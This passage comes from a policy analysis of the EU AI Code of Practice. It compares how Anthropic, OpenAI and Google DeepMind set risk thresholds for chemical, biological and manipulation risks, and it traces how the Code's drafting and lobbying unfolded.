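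The same method gives a partial answer for "acceptable": it favours caution but doesn't set a numerical threshold. The word's ordinary meaning is little help because it doesn't specify to whom the risk must be acceptable. The Act defines risk by both probability and severity, so a provider can't dismiss a catastrophe merely because it is unlikely. The Code's recitals also invoke the precautionary principle for risks that nobody can yet assess fully, and they require signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. That aim is hard to reconcile with a reading that would allow any level of risk.

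In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that providers take positions on what "safe" means and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose these positions as decisions. This is somewhat overstated for signatories, who must describe in the Model Report how they decided to go ahead, and must also keep a record of their key decisions in case the AI Office asks. But a provider could do both and still present a choice about tolerable harm as if it were a test result.

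### An invented example

Two hypothetical providers, A and B, test their models on the same set of expert hacking tasks. Each treats a certain score as the start of a tier that requires it to add safeguards. All figures are made up.

Provider A starts the tier at 60%. It thinks its testers may be missing up to 10 percentage points of the model's ability, and it expects better tools and updates to add another 8 after release. It subtracts both from 60% and starts to act at a score of 42%. Its new model scores 45%, so the model's real ability could be 55% today and 63% after a few months of improvements, which is inside the tier. Provider A adds safeguards and reassesses the model before release.

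Provider B uses the same margin but starts the tier at 80%, so it acts only at 62%. Its model also scores 45%, so it releases the model without the safeguards. It would do the same with a model that scored 61%, which Provider A would place in the tier even without a margin.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the tier | 60% | 80% |
| Allowance for under-elicitation | 10 points | 10 points |
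| Allowance for capability gains | 8 points | 8 points |
| Score at which the provider acts | 42% | 62% |
| What happens to a model that scores 45% | Safeguards and reassessment | Release without the safeguards |

Providers can also choose how to calculate the margin. If Provider A treated the two allowances as independent random errors, it could combine them as the square root of 10² + 8², or about 13 points. It would then act only when the score reached 47%, and its model would also fall below that level. Simple addition seems better here because both problems make the test score too low, but the Code requires neither method.

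Provider B's tier meets all three formal conditions: it is based on a capability, it is measurable, and the model has not reached it. The margin is not an obstacle either, because it is the same size as Provider A's. If anything in the Code rules out 80%, it is the requirement that tiers be appropriate and that providers justify them.

The cyber risk described in Appendix 1 includes significantly lowering the barriers for attackers. If Provider B's own analysis, or published research, showed that models scoring 65% already let amateurs carry out serious attacks, a tier that starts at 80% would come too late. Provider B could then not show that the tier ensures acceptable risk.

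The AI Office could also compare the two frameworks. Provider B's framework has to be state of the art, and Provider B would need a good explanation for starting its tier 20 points higher than Provider A on the same test. But the AI Office could no longer make this argument if Provider A also moved to 80%. The comparison is also much harder in practice, because real providers often use different tests. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological risk evaluations are difficult to compare across providers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

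Evidence of this kind helps if the providers disagree about the facts. But suppose they agree that a model scoring 65% would create a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack causing €10 billion of damage. Provider A finds this risk intolerable, while Provider B thinks the model's benefits justify it. Measure 4.1 can't settle which provider is right, so the answer would depend on how the AI Office, and ultimately the courts, interpreted "acceptable".

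### Is the guidance on tiers too thin?

Opinions differ on the Code's level of detail. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) welcomes the Code for making the Act's general duties concrete and expects it to push companies towards safer practices. Kyrychenko and colleagues complain of "insufficient operational guidance". They argue that companies know what they have to measure but not how, so each must develop its own approach.

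Part of the evidence for this complaint comes from the earlier draft. The complaint is overstated where it concerns testing, given how much Appendix 3 specifies, but it is fair about the risk tiers. The Code contains no sample tier, no method for choosing where a tier should start, and no example of an unacceptable risk.

Outside groups have filled some of the gap. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an example framework that draws mainly on the Code and that anyone may copy. It has sections on the acceptance decision, similarly safe models and timelines to higher tiers. But some sections are placeholders, and METR warns that the document may not fully comply with the Code.

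Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority set the acceptable probability of failure for an AI system and the conditions in which it applies. Statistical tests would then establish an upper bound on the system's actual failure rate. They write that no major AI framework defines acceptable risk quantitatively, whereas in aviation a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours.

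The proposal is mainly about high-risk AI systems such as automated braking, and its tests deliberately exclude malicious attacks. They are therefore unsuitable for most of the Code's specified risks, where the main worry is misuse. The proposed division of labour between authority and provider could still apply under the Code.

The main argument against fixed numbers is that they would quickly become outdated, as is already happening to the Act's fixed compute threshold. *Regulating AI Agents* also accepts that leaving choices to providers may help the rules adapt.

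The argument that fixed thresholds become outdated as models improve is convincing against writing test scores into the Code. A regulator learns much less from a score of 60% on a particular set of tasks once every new model reaches it. The argument is weaker against a limit on harm. If a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack is too high today, better models won't make it acceptable in two years. But nobody can estimate these probabilities with much confidence, so a provider could meet such a limit by using optimistic estimates.

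Numerical thresholds also don't have to be in the Code. Its chairs recommended a review about every two years, emergency updates in rare cases, and ongoing AI Office guidance on how to comply. Signatories already accept that they must interpret the chapter in line with the AI Office's guidance on the Act. The AI Office could therefore publish reference tiers for cyber offence, revise them every year, and ask any provider whose tiers start higher to explain why.

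## How signatories have drawn their thresholds

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code, and each publishes thresholds for the most dangerous capabilities its models might have. Their thresholds for chemical and biological weapons cover similar capabilities but differ in how much harm counts and what must happen once a model reaches the threshold. There is much less to compare on harmful manipulation.

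### Which documents contain the thresholds

Signatories give their full frameworks to the AI Office, but the public often sees a different document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is a public summary of the framework it wrote for the Code. It also serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026. OpenAI still bases its own safety decisions on an older policy, the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026).

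Anthropic also has two documents. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53 and other regulation. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary and explains its thresholds at length, but these aren't necessarily the thresholds Anthropic has given the AI Office.

Google seems to use a single document, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). It doesn't mention the Code, but it defines frontier models in nearly the same words as the AI Act.

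| Company | Document | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Public summary for the Code, and framework for SB 53 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | OpenAI's own policy |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025 | SB 53 and other regulation |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Anthropic's own policy |
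| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Google's own policy, with no separate compliance document |

In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a member of the research group GovAI reviewed Google's update and tentatively welcomed the company's use of a single document, arguing that the other two companies didn't need separate ones. Two documents make it harder for outsiders to tell which thresholds the AI Office could hold a company to.

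### Chemical and biological weapons

All three companies define these thresholds by "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what someone could do without it. The table leaves out OpenAI's Tier 1, which covers models that offer little more than a search engine does or give experts minor help.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat (Tier 2) | Helps attackers with low to medium resources, with a material risk of "significant" harm | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could be catastrophic |
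| Higher threshold | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help (Tier 3) | Helps the same attackers, with additional expected harm on a "severe" scale | Replaces the rare specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon |
| Uplift compared with | Tools available in 2021 (Tier 2) | No generative AI | The best AI models of 2023 (higher threshold) |

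OpenAI's Tier 2 and Anthropic's lower threshold are nearly the same. Both concern someone with a basic technical background who wants to make an existing kind of weapon. Both companies' higher thresholds involve new weapons, but OpenAI's concerns an expert assisted by the model, while Anthropic's concerns a team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists.

Google's two levels concern the same attackers and differ only in the amount of harm. Google doesn't define "significant" or "severe", and the GovAI reviewer asks it to explain the difference. Without an explanation, an outsider can't tell whether a model that could help someone kill 200 people has reached the lower level or the higher one.

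OpenAI and Anthropic are more specific about harm, but their figures differ widely. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Anthropic's higher threshold concerns weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19, which killed millions. OpenAI's figure determines which risks its framework covers, while Anthropic's helps define one threshold, but they still show how much the meaning of "catastrophic" can vary between companies.

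Google's models may also have reached the company's highest tier. METR noted in August 2025 that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had each, as a precaution, treated their model as possibly having reached a threshold of this kind. Under the Code, a company whose models have definitely reached such a threshold needs a higher tier.

OpenAI and Anthropic define that higher tier in their written frameworks. In April 2026 Google added a level below its critical one but none above it. If a Google model has now reached the critical level, Google's public framework has no unreached tier for this risk, though Google may have defined one in the version it gives the AI Office.

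Signatories pay much less attention to nuclear and radiological weapons than to chemical and biological ones, although the Code groups all four in one specified risk. OpenAI argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and its two upper tiers mention only biological and chemical threats. Anthropic's voluntary thresholds also cover only chemical and biological weapons, but its compliance framework covers all four kinds. These omissions may be reasonable, since fissile material is very hard to obtain, but a signatory would still have to justify them to the AI Office.

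### Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold

None of the definitions in the table contains a test score. OpenAI sets pass marks for its tests in advance, but its public framework doesn't give them. A low score can show that a model hasn't reached a tier, while a high score only leads to further checks, such as expert attempts to misuse the model. The company then makes what it calls a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

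Google sets "alert thresholds" somewhat below its critical levels. When a model reaches one, Google examines how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. If Google concludes that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it can move the alert threshold as part of its response. This is sensible if the original test was too easy, but it lets Google adjust its early warning after seeing the result.

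Anthropic relies least on fixed tests. It says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it prefers to require a convincing argument for safety. Its policy once included a sixfold buffer in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods). Anthropic removed that figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer.

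OpenAI's safety margin is a rule of caution rather than a number. The company assumes that a model may be more capable than a single round of testing shows, and it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. This is probably better than an arbitrary percentage if OpenAI applies the rule consistently. Outsiders can't check that from the framework, because it doesn't define how much doubt is enough to treat a threshold as crossed.

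When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it decided that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. But it wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and needed assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". The Code requires "measurable" tiers. If a developer with full access to its model has to rely on subjective judgement, the AI Office will find the result very hard to check.

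### Harmful manipulation

OpenAI's public framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation. The section on this risk refers to "this risk tier" but never defines one, and calls the company's approach "exploratory". OpenAI estimates probability and severity for the other three specified risks, but not yet for this one. It argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, because much of the danger comes from how people use a model, for instance in an influence operation.

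That argument has some merit, but the Code requires capability tiers for manipulation too. Unless OpenAI's full framework contains tiers that the summary omits, the company is not doing what it agreed to do.

Google has one level for manipulation, also labelled exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably result in severe additional harm. The safeguards are broadly the same as for Google's other misuse risks: protection against model theft, measures against misuse, and a written safety case before general release. Google recommends against stricter security because harm from manipulation develops more slowly and society has other defences.

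Google has also developed a way to measure manipulation. In a study that Google DeepMind (2026) described in March, researchers recorded people's attitudes, randomly assigned them to a group without AI or to one of two AI groups, and then measured their attitudes and behaviour again. They looked at how well the model changed minds and how readily it used manipulative tactics. Such an experiment could support a measurable tier, but the framework doesn't specify how large a change in belief counts as "substantial".

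Anthropic's voluntary policy contains no threshold for manipulation. Its compliance framework does cover the risk, according to the July 2026 update of Anthropic's transparency page, which also describes a tiered system for evaluating models against the framework's risks. When Anthropic announced the framework in December 2025, it did not list manipulation among the risks. The company may have added it later, or may have left it out of an announcement that was mainly about Californian law.

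### What makes a risk acceptable

Google has the simplest rule for models below its thresholds. If a model reaches none of them, Google deems its risk acceptable, on the grounds that it lacks the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. Whether Google accepts a model's risk under this rule therefore depends entirely on where the thresholds are, so the meaning of words like "severe" matters a lot.

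If a model reaches a misuse level, Google judges the risk that remains after safeguards. It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often similar misuse has happened, and what other public models can do. It also aims to keep safeguards proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". Google requires these safeguards against misuse only for external releases, and relies on background checks and access restrictions for its own staff. The Code also covers internal use, so this approach could be defensible only if Google showed that those controls make the internal risk acceptable.

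OpenAI also weighs the scale and probability of harm against the strength of its safeguards, and won't release a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". Its public framework doesn't set those levels or tie particular safeguards to each tier.

Anthropic asks whether a model's benefits to the world justify its risks, and publishes its reasoning in a risk report every three to six months. It also lists the safeguards it plans for each threshold. At the lower chemical and biological threshold, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, which include filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for vetted users, and rewards for people who find ways around the filters.

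At the higher threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry be able to withstand even well-resourced attackers, but it doesn't commit to meeting that standard on its own. Doing so would probably require security around level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic does promise to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats.

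All three companies define acceptable risk by how much remains after safeguards, not just by whether the safeguards are in place. But none of them states how much remaining risk is too much, so outsiders can check the safeguards far more easily than the risk.

### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

Google and Anthropic both take into account what other developers do, but in different ways. Under Google DeepMind's framework, if another company already offers a similarly capable model with few safeguards, the additional risk from releasing Google's model is "likely low", and Google can count this towards finding the risk acceptable. Google can also accept weaker protection against model theft than it normally recommends if other developers protect similar models to the same level.

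This is at odds with how Google defines its thresholds. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, so a model's measured uplift doesn't fall when rival models catch up. But when Google decides whether to release the model, it can compare it with those rivals, so the standard for safeguards can change even though the threshold doesn't.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no such clause.

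Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It says this hasn't happened yet.

Under the new policy, Anthropic can justify going ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. If it does so when the industry-wide risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain the benefits of continuing. If the argument is a major part of its justification, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must approve the risk report.

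Anthropic also makes promises that depend on its competitors. These mainly concern models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | It will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All relevant competitors can make such an argument | It will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
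| One competitor adopts a better safeguard at similar cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay |

The table has no entry for a close competitor with weak safeguards, which is the case that worries Anthropic most. The company writes that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the table doesn't cover, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

Whether such clauses fit Measure 4.1 depends partly on what counts as a model's risk. The Code concerns systemic risks "stemming from the model". A company could argue that an attacker who can already use a rival's unprotected model gains almost nothing from a second one, so almost no risk stems from the second model. This argument can be correct as a description of cause and effect.

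But every company can make the same argument. Suppose five companies offer models that could help an amateur make a pathogen. The yearly chance of an attack is 0.1% if all five have good safeguards and 1% if at least one doesn't. (These figures are invented.) Once one company drops its safeguards, the others add very little risk by dropping theirs. The other four could each find their own additional risk acceptable while the public faces a tenfold increase in the risk of an attack.

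The second company's safeguards could also become important again if a regulator made the first company fix or withdraw its model, since attackers would then turn to the next unprotected one. This reply is weaker if the first company has published its model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

The Code's rule on safe reference models supports a strict reading. A rival's model with few safeguards would rarely qualify as a safe reference model, because the provider wouldn't know it well enough and would have reason to think its risks are unacceptable. It would be odd if the provider couldn't use such a model to justify simpler testing of a new model, but could use it to justify releasing the new model with weaker safeguards.

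Google's clause is probably compatible with the Code if a competitor's model is only one consideration and Google can still show that the overall risk is acceptable. If the comparison were decisive on its own, the clause would be hard to reconcile with the duty to justify how the criteria "ensure" acceptable risk. OpenAI's clause should be judged the same way if the company ever applied it to a model covered by the Code.

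Anthropic's policy conflicts more sharply with the Code, because the company commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the industry's total risk. Under Measure 4.2, the company can't go ahead with a model whose systemic risk is unacceptable, regardless of the risks from rivals' models. But Anthropic covers regulatory duties that differ from its voluntary policy in separate documents, so the policy alone doesn't put the company in breach.

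### What changed after the Code

Some changes fit the Code's requirements closely. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its manipulation level on 22 September 2025, about two months after the Commission published the Code. Version 3.1 added a section on how Google decides whether risks are acceptable. The factors in that section include capability gains after the assessment and the chance that someone circumvents or disables the safeguards. The Code requires the safety margin to cover both.

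California's SB 53 also requires developers to publish a framework, so the Code wasn't the only cause. Anthropic's December 2025 announcement of its compliance framework discusses SB 53 without mentioning the Code, and OpenAI wrote its public framework for both. Manipulation is the better sign of European influence, because the Code singles it out and SB 53 doesn't.

The Code requires signatories to forecast when their models will reach higher risk tiers. The public frameworks of OpenAI and Google don't include these forecasts, and neither does Anthropic's voluntary policy. The companies may well have given their forecasts to the AI Office, but the public can't compare them with what happened.

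OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) appeared on 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began to apply. It describes in general terms how the company's practices match the Code, citing testing before release, published reports on models, work with outside experts and the company's two frameworks. For cyber offence, it outlines a programme that gives verified defenders access to OpenAI's most capable models, and the company's work with European cybersecurity agencies.

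The account contains no thresholds, test results or forecasts. Readers can learn from it that OpenAI has a process for deciding whether a model is too dangerous, but not what would make a model too dangerous.

Anthropic has made the most frequent changes since the Code. It rewrote its voluntary policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. Three of those revisions changed the wording of a threshold. The April and July revisions changed the one for automated AI research, and the May revision changed the one for novel chemical and biological weapons.

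In July, Anthropic clarified what counts as a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. A model would not cross the threshold if the overall pace of progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic explains that the threshold should capture runaway acceleration, which it admits has been difficult to define. The change may be an improvement, but it excludes a case that an outsider could reasonably have counted. Anthropic does at least publish each change with an explanation.

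### How close the thresholds are

METR's template shows what a more measurable framework could look like. Its example tier for cyber offence begins when a model can succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The tier for AI research begins when a model can succeed half the time at machine-learning projects of that length, or more than doubles researchers' speed. A company and a regulator could still disagree about which challenges to use, but both could test whether a model meets the threshold.

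For biological and chemical weapons, METR presumes that a model has reached the tier if it scores about as well on biology tests as the three models whose developers had already taken precautions. The tier covers only weapons that could kill more than 100 people. Before release, the company has to verify the identity of anyone who wants the model's advanced abilities in this area, and confirm that thousands of hours of attacks on its safeguards have found no general way past them.

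METR writes in its November 2025 revision that it doesn't believe the example reduces risks to acceptable levels. The revision marks which parts come from the Code, from SB 53 or from neither. METR's template for manipulation was still largely a placeholder in August 2025, with a note that a developer should define a measurable tier.

Outside comparisons of company frameworks with the Code predate the frameworks' latest versions. In July 2025, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched company practices to the Code's safety and security measures. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared the Code's text with company frameworks, including xAI's, dated 20 August 2025. Anthropic and Google have since replaced the versions it used, and OpenAI has added a second framework.

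The thresholds are converging most clearly on what kind of help with biological and chemical weapons should cause concern. Anthropic, OpenAI and METR all have a threshold for help that lets non-experts make known weapons, and Google's concern with poorly resourced attackers is similar. This agreement partly predates the Code, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all taken precautions by August 2025 for models near such a threshold.

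The signatories show less sign of converging on how much harm is tolerable. OpenAI and Google judge the risk that remains after safeguards but do not state a limit, while Anthropic's voluntary policy moved further from an absolute standard seven months after the Code appeared. The companies could therefore agree that a model has become dangerous and still disagree about whether to release it. The published thresholds for manipulation are too undeveloped to show a trend.

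## How the Code was drafted, and who influenced it

The second draft of the Code, from December 2024, required a provider's risk tiers to follow any guidance from the AI Office, including guidance on which level of risk was unacceptable. The final text has no such clause. No public source seems to show who wanted it removed, but campaigners, journalists and the chairs, in their own notes, have revealed a fair amount about who had access to the drafters and what those people asked for.

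### From the call to publication

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set out a nine-month plan. The Office would choose independent experts as chairs, who would write a first draft based on a public consultation and then revise it over three rounds of comments.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office opens the call |
| 30 September 2024 | Kick-off plenary |
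| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 2 May 2025 | Deadline in the AI Act |
| 3 July 2025 | Closing plenary |
| 10 July 2025 | Publication |

The third draft came about three weeks late. According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, the chairs wanted it to reflect the feedback and be legally robust. The final text missed the Act's deadline by about two months.

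Academics and other independent experts could volunteer as chairs or vice-chairs. The AI Office chose among them based on expertise, ability to run such a process, and independence, which meant having no financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality. The work was unpaid and took time every week. Most of the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs came from universities and research institutes, and one vice-chair, Alexander Zacherl, had worked at DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute.

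The first of the four working groups covered transparency and copyright. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the second, on identifying and assessing systemic risks. Bengio's group handled technical safeguards, and Schaake's handled governance inside companies. Judging by Farrell and Emborg's list, the two law professors among the thirteen both worked on transparency and copyright, and the systemic-risk rules were written mainly by AI researchers and policy specialists.

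The AI Office organised meetings and gave the chairs legal advice. Under the call, the second working group was to start from a list of risks that the Office proposed.

Participants met online after each draft, with one representative per organisation in each working group. They could also comment in writing. The call allowed two weeks for this, but the chairs gave them 27 days on the second draft (over Christmas) and 19 on the third. The first draft drew 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The chairs had to turn these into a single text and had no duty to follow the majority.

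Providers also had separate workshops with the chairs in each drafting round. The Commission explained in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice* (2024) that this was because Article 56 makes providers the Code's main addressees. The first workshop took place three weeks before the first draft appeared. It followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. The AI Office promised to send high-level minutes to all plenary participants.

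### How the threshold rules changed

The chairs let providers define their own tiers by December 2024, so this was not a last-minute concession. In their notes to that month's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they say they brought together requirements from across the first draft and clarified the purpose of tiers. Later changes concerned how far public bodies and common standards would constrain the provider's choice.

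| | Second draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that need tiers | Every systemic risk the provider identifies | The four specified risks; other criteria are possible for the rest |
| Basis for a tier | Capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm, scale of use, or a mix | Capabilities, with other measures only as an addition |
| Unacceptable tier | At least one for each risk | Not required |
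| Comparison between providers | A fixed and comparable scale "where possible" | Not required |
| AI Office guidance | Tiers follow it, including on the unacceptable level | Signatories interpret the chapter in line with it |
| Forecasts | For every tier not yet reached, with milestones on the way | For exceeding the highest tier reached so far |
| When the framework must be ready | Before the final training run | As late as two weeks before release |

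The final rules are tighter about the form of a tier but looser on substance.

Losing the unacceptable tier matters somewhat less than it seems, because the second draft let a provider define a tier as unacceptable only if safeguards were absent, and then release the model once it had added them. But the provider also had to state, where appropriate, that safeguards for a tier did not exist yet, which in effect would have named a capability at which it had to stop.

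The clause on AI Office guidance is probably the bigger loss, because it would have let the Office specify an unacceptable level of risk without anyone reopening the Code. It applied only where guidance was available, and the Office would first have had to write some. The Office can still publish guidance on the Act, but a provider could now argue that the chairs considered giving the Office this role and decided against it.

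The chairs had also raised the possibility of "if-then" rules in the Code itself. If a model had a specified capability, the provider would add a specified safeguard, and an indicator would track whether the safeguard worked. The final Code leaves the choice of both capability and safeguard to the provider.

### Performance indicators and outside evaluators

The second draft came with dozens of key performance indicators, which the chairs described as preliminary. One target was for 100% of identified risks to have an unacceptable tier. Another was for other people to have reproduced half of the evaluations a provider relied on for its highest tier. A third was for the engineering time spent drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities to be 75% of the time spent on the company's largest non-safety project.

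The chairs dropped the indicators from the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), sharpened the reporting commitments, and told participants not to expect indicators in the final Code. The Act didn't require them to keep any, and the call had promised indicators only "as appropriate".

These indicators measured effort and procedure. They would have given the AI Office the same types of figures from every company, but would not have limited how dangerous a model could be. A provider could have scored 100% on the first indicator by setting its unacceptable tier extremely high.

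The history of external evaluation gives less support to the view that the text only got weaker. In their notes to the second draft, the chairs report that providers called the market for outside evaluators immature and feared that a strict duty would turn into approval before release. Other participants wanted mandatory outside testing. The chairs decided to require outside evaluation of a given risk only if the provider couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to do the assessment itself. If a provider searched in good faith for an outside evaluator and found none, it could rely on its own assessment.

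The final Code keeps that last exception but looks stricter about the comparison it requires. To avoid outside evaluation this way, a provider must now compare its model with a safe reference model that it knows well. The second draft, from December, allowed a comparison with any systemic-risk model on the EU market, including a competitor's.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the first draft listed six types of systemic risk, including large-scale discrimination. The second draft had five, because the chairs folded automated AI research into loss of human oversight. Illegal discrimination was still on the list, with examples including biased models in high-stakes decisions affecting large numbers of people.

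The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states, and reported on them in their April 2025 investigation, *Coded for Privileged Access*. Both companies argued, in identical words, for moving discrimination to the optional risks. The chairs did so in the third draft, under which a provider had to check for discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

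Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen to express "grave concern" that the drafts were watering down the Act, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). They included Brando Benifei, who had steered the law through Parliament. In June, more than 40 signatories, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, wrote to the Commission's president. They complained that the March draft had made assessments of the impact on fundamental rights optional, according to CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*.

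A decent legal argument supports the change. The Act covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and an old, fairly weak model can discriminate against job applicants as much as a new one can. The second draft itself attributed the risk to a model's propensities.

But the Act's definition lists fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk can harm. If thousands of employers build on one model, its biases can spread to all of them, which is close to what the Act means by a risk that propagates at scale. Whether such bias counts as a systemic risk depends on how strictly one reads "specific to" in the definition. The MEPs' letter is good evidence of what Parliament's negotiators wanted, but they were only one side in the negotiations, so it can't settle what the compromise text means.

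In their notes to the second draft, the chairs argued in general terms for a short compulsory list of risks. They wanted a fixed starting point and the flexibility to add risks as these became better defined. Their criteria included whether a provider could assess a risk at the model level and whether others had already shown how to do so.

Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 complained that the second draft's other list, which included harm to fundamental rights, was optional. She was only partly right, because signatories had to consider those risks, though they could then decide not to treat them as systemic. The final Code works in much the same way. Her other objection, that companies will decide what is foreseeable, is still valid.

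How much this matters in practice depends on what else the law covers. Civil society groups feared that the burden would fall entirely on the companies that build products on these models. The Act's rules for high-risk systems cover many of those products, such as hiring tools, but the Digital Omnibus has delayed those rules.

### Who took part

Political scientists usually judge the legitimacy of a process like the Code's drafting by who took part, whether the procedure was fair and open, and whether the result was good. The drafting was strongest on participation.

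Published counts of participants vary mainly because they measure different things. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 people attended the first meeting. In July 2025, the Commission credited "over 1,000 stakeholders" in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Corporate Europe Observatory writes that over 1,000 expressed interest and that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. These figures are consistent because one organisation could send a different person to each working group.

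The best estimate is that about 1,000 people from nearly 400 organisations took part in the drafting. Some accounts give more than 1,400, well above what the Commission's announcements support. That figure may come from adding the roughly 430 submissions to the 2024 consultation, which would count many participants twice.

The rules for taking part were fairly open. Companies needed existing or planned operations in the EU, while academics could join from anywhere. Civil society groups had to be present in the EU and representative of the people they spoke for. Every organisation had to be in the EU's register of lobbyists. The chairs also met national representatives on the AI Board and a working group of the European Parliament.

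Google nevertheless told the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. This was true, as only around 30 companies were on the reported list for the provider workshops. But the numbers mattered little because the process had no votes, and Google could speak to the chairs in a way that most other participants could not.

The number of participants overstates how much many organisations could contribute. Civil society groups often had one or two people following all the drafts alongside their other work. Some participants, including Reporters Without Borders, eventually left. Others stayed because they feared the Code would be weaker without them, although they worried that their participation would be taken as approval.

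### Whether the procedure was fair and open

The complaint about privileged access rests mainly on the provider workshops. Fifteen US companies were invited, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. Everyone else was limited to the working groups and plenaries. Participants there couldn't unmute themselves or write in a chat, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Civil society organisations got a workshop only after the third draft. Van der Geest recalls officials telling them then that only minor changes were still possible.

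Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcements, which invited providers to workshops in addition to the meetings open to everyone.

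The Commission could have answered better by citing Article 56, which gives civil society and academics only a supporting role. Jimmy Farrell, whose think tank took an interest in the Code throughout, told the investigators that one could see the arrangement as a compromise, since the Act didn't require the Office to include civil society at all. The chairs also needed information that providers had about their models.

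That justifies separate workshops but not secrecy about them. The AI Office promised minutes in the call, before the first workshop, and again in December. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that other participants never received them. If so, the Office broke the only promise that would have let outsiders respond to what providers said. The evidence comes from unnamed sources speaking to a campaign group, but the promise is on record, and the Office could easily refute the claim by producing the minutes.

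Rightsholders had similar complaints. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) calls the procedure flawed and favourable to the AI industry. The Council's secretary general, Nicole Pfister Fetz, asked for a list of individual participants and didn't get one, so she wrote down names from the screen during meetings and looked for allies afterwards.

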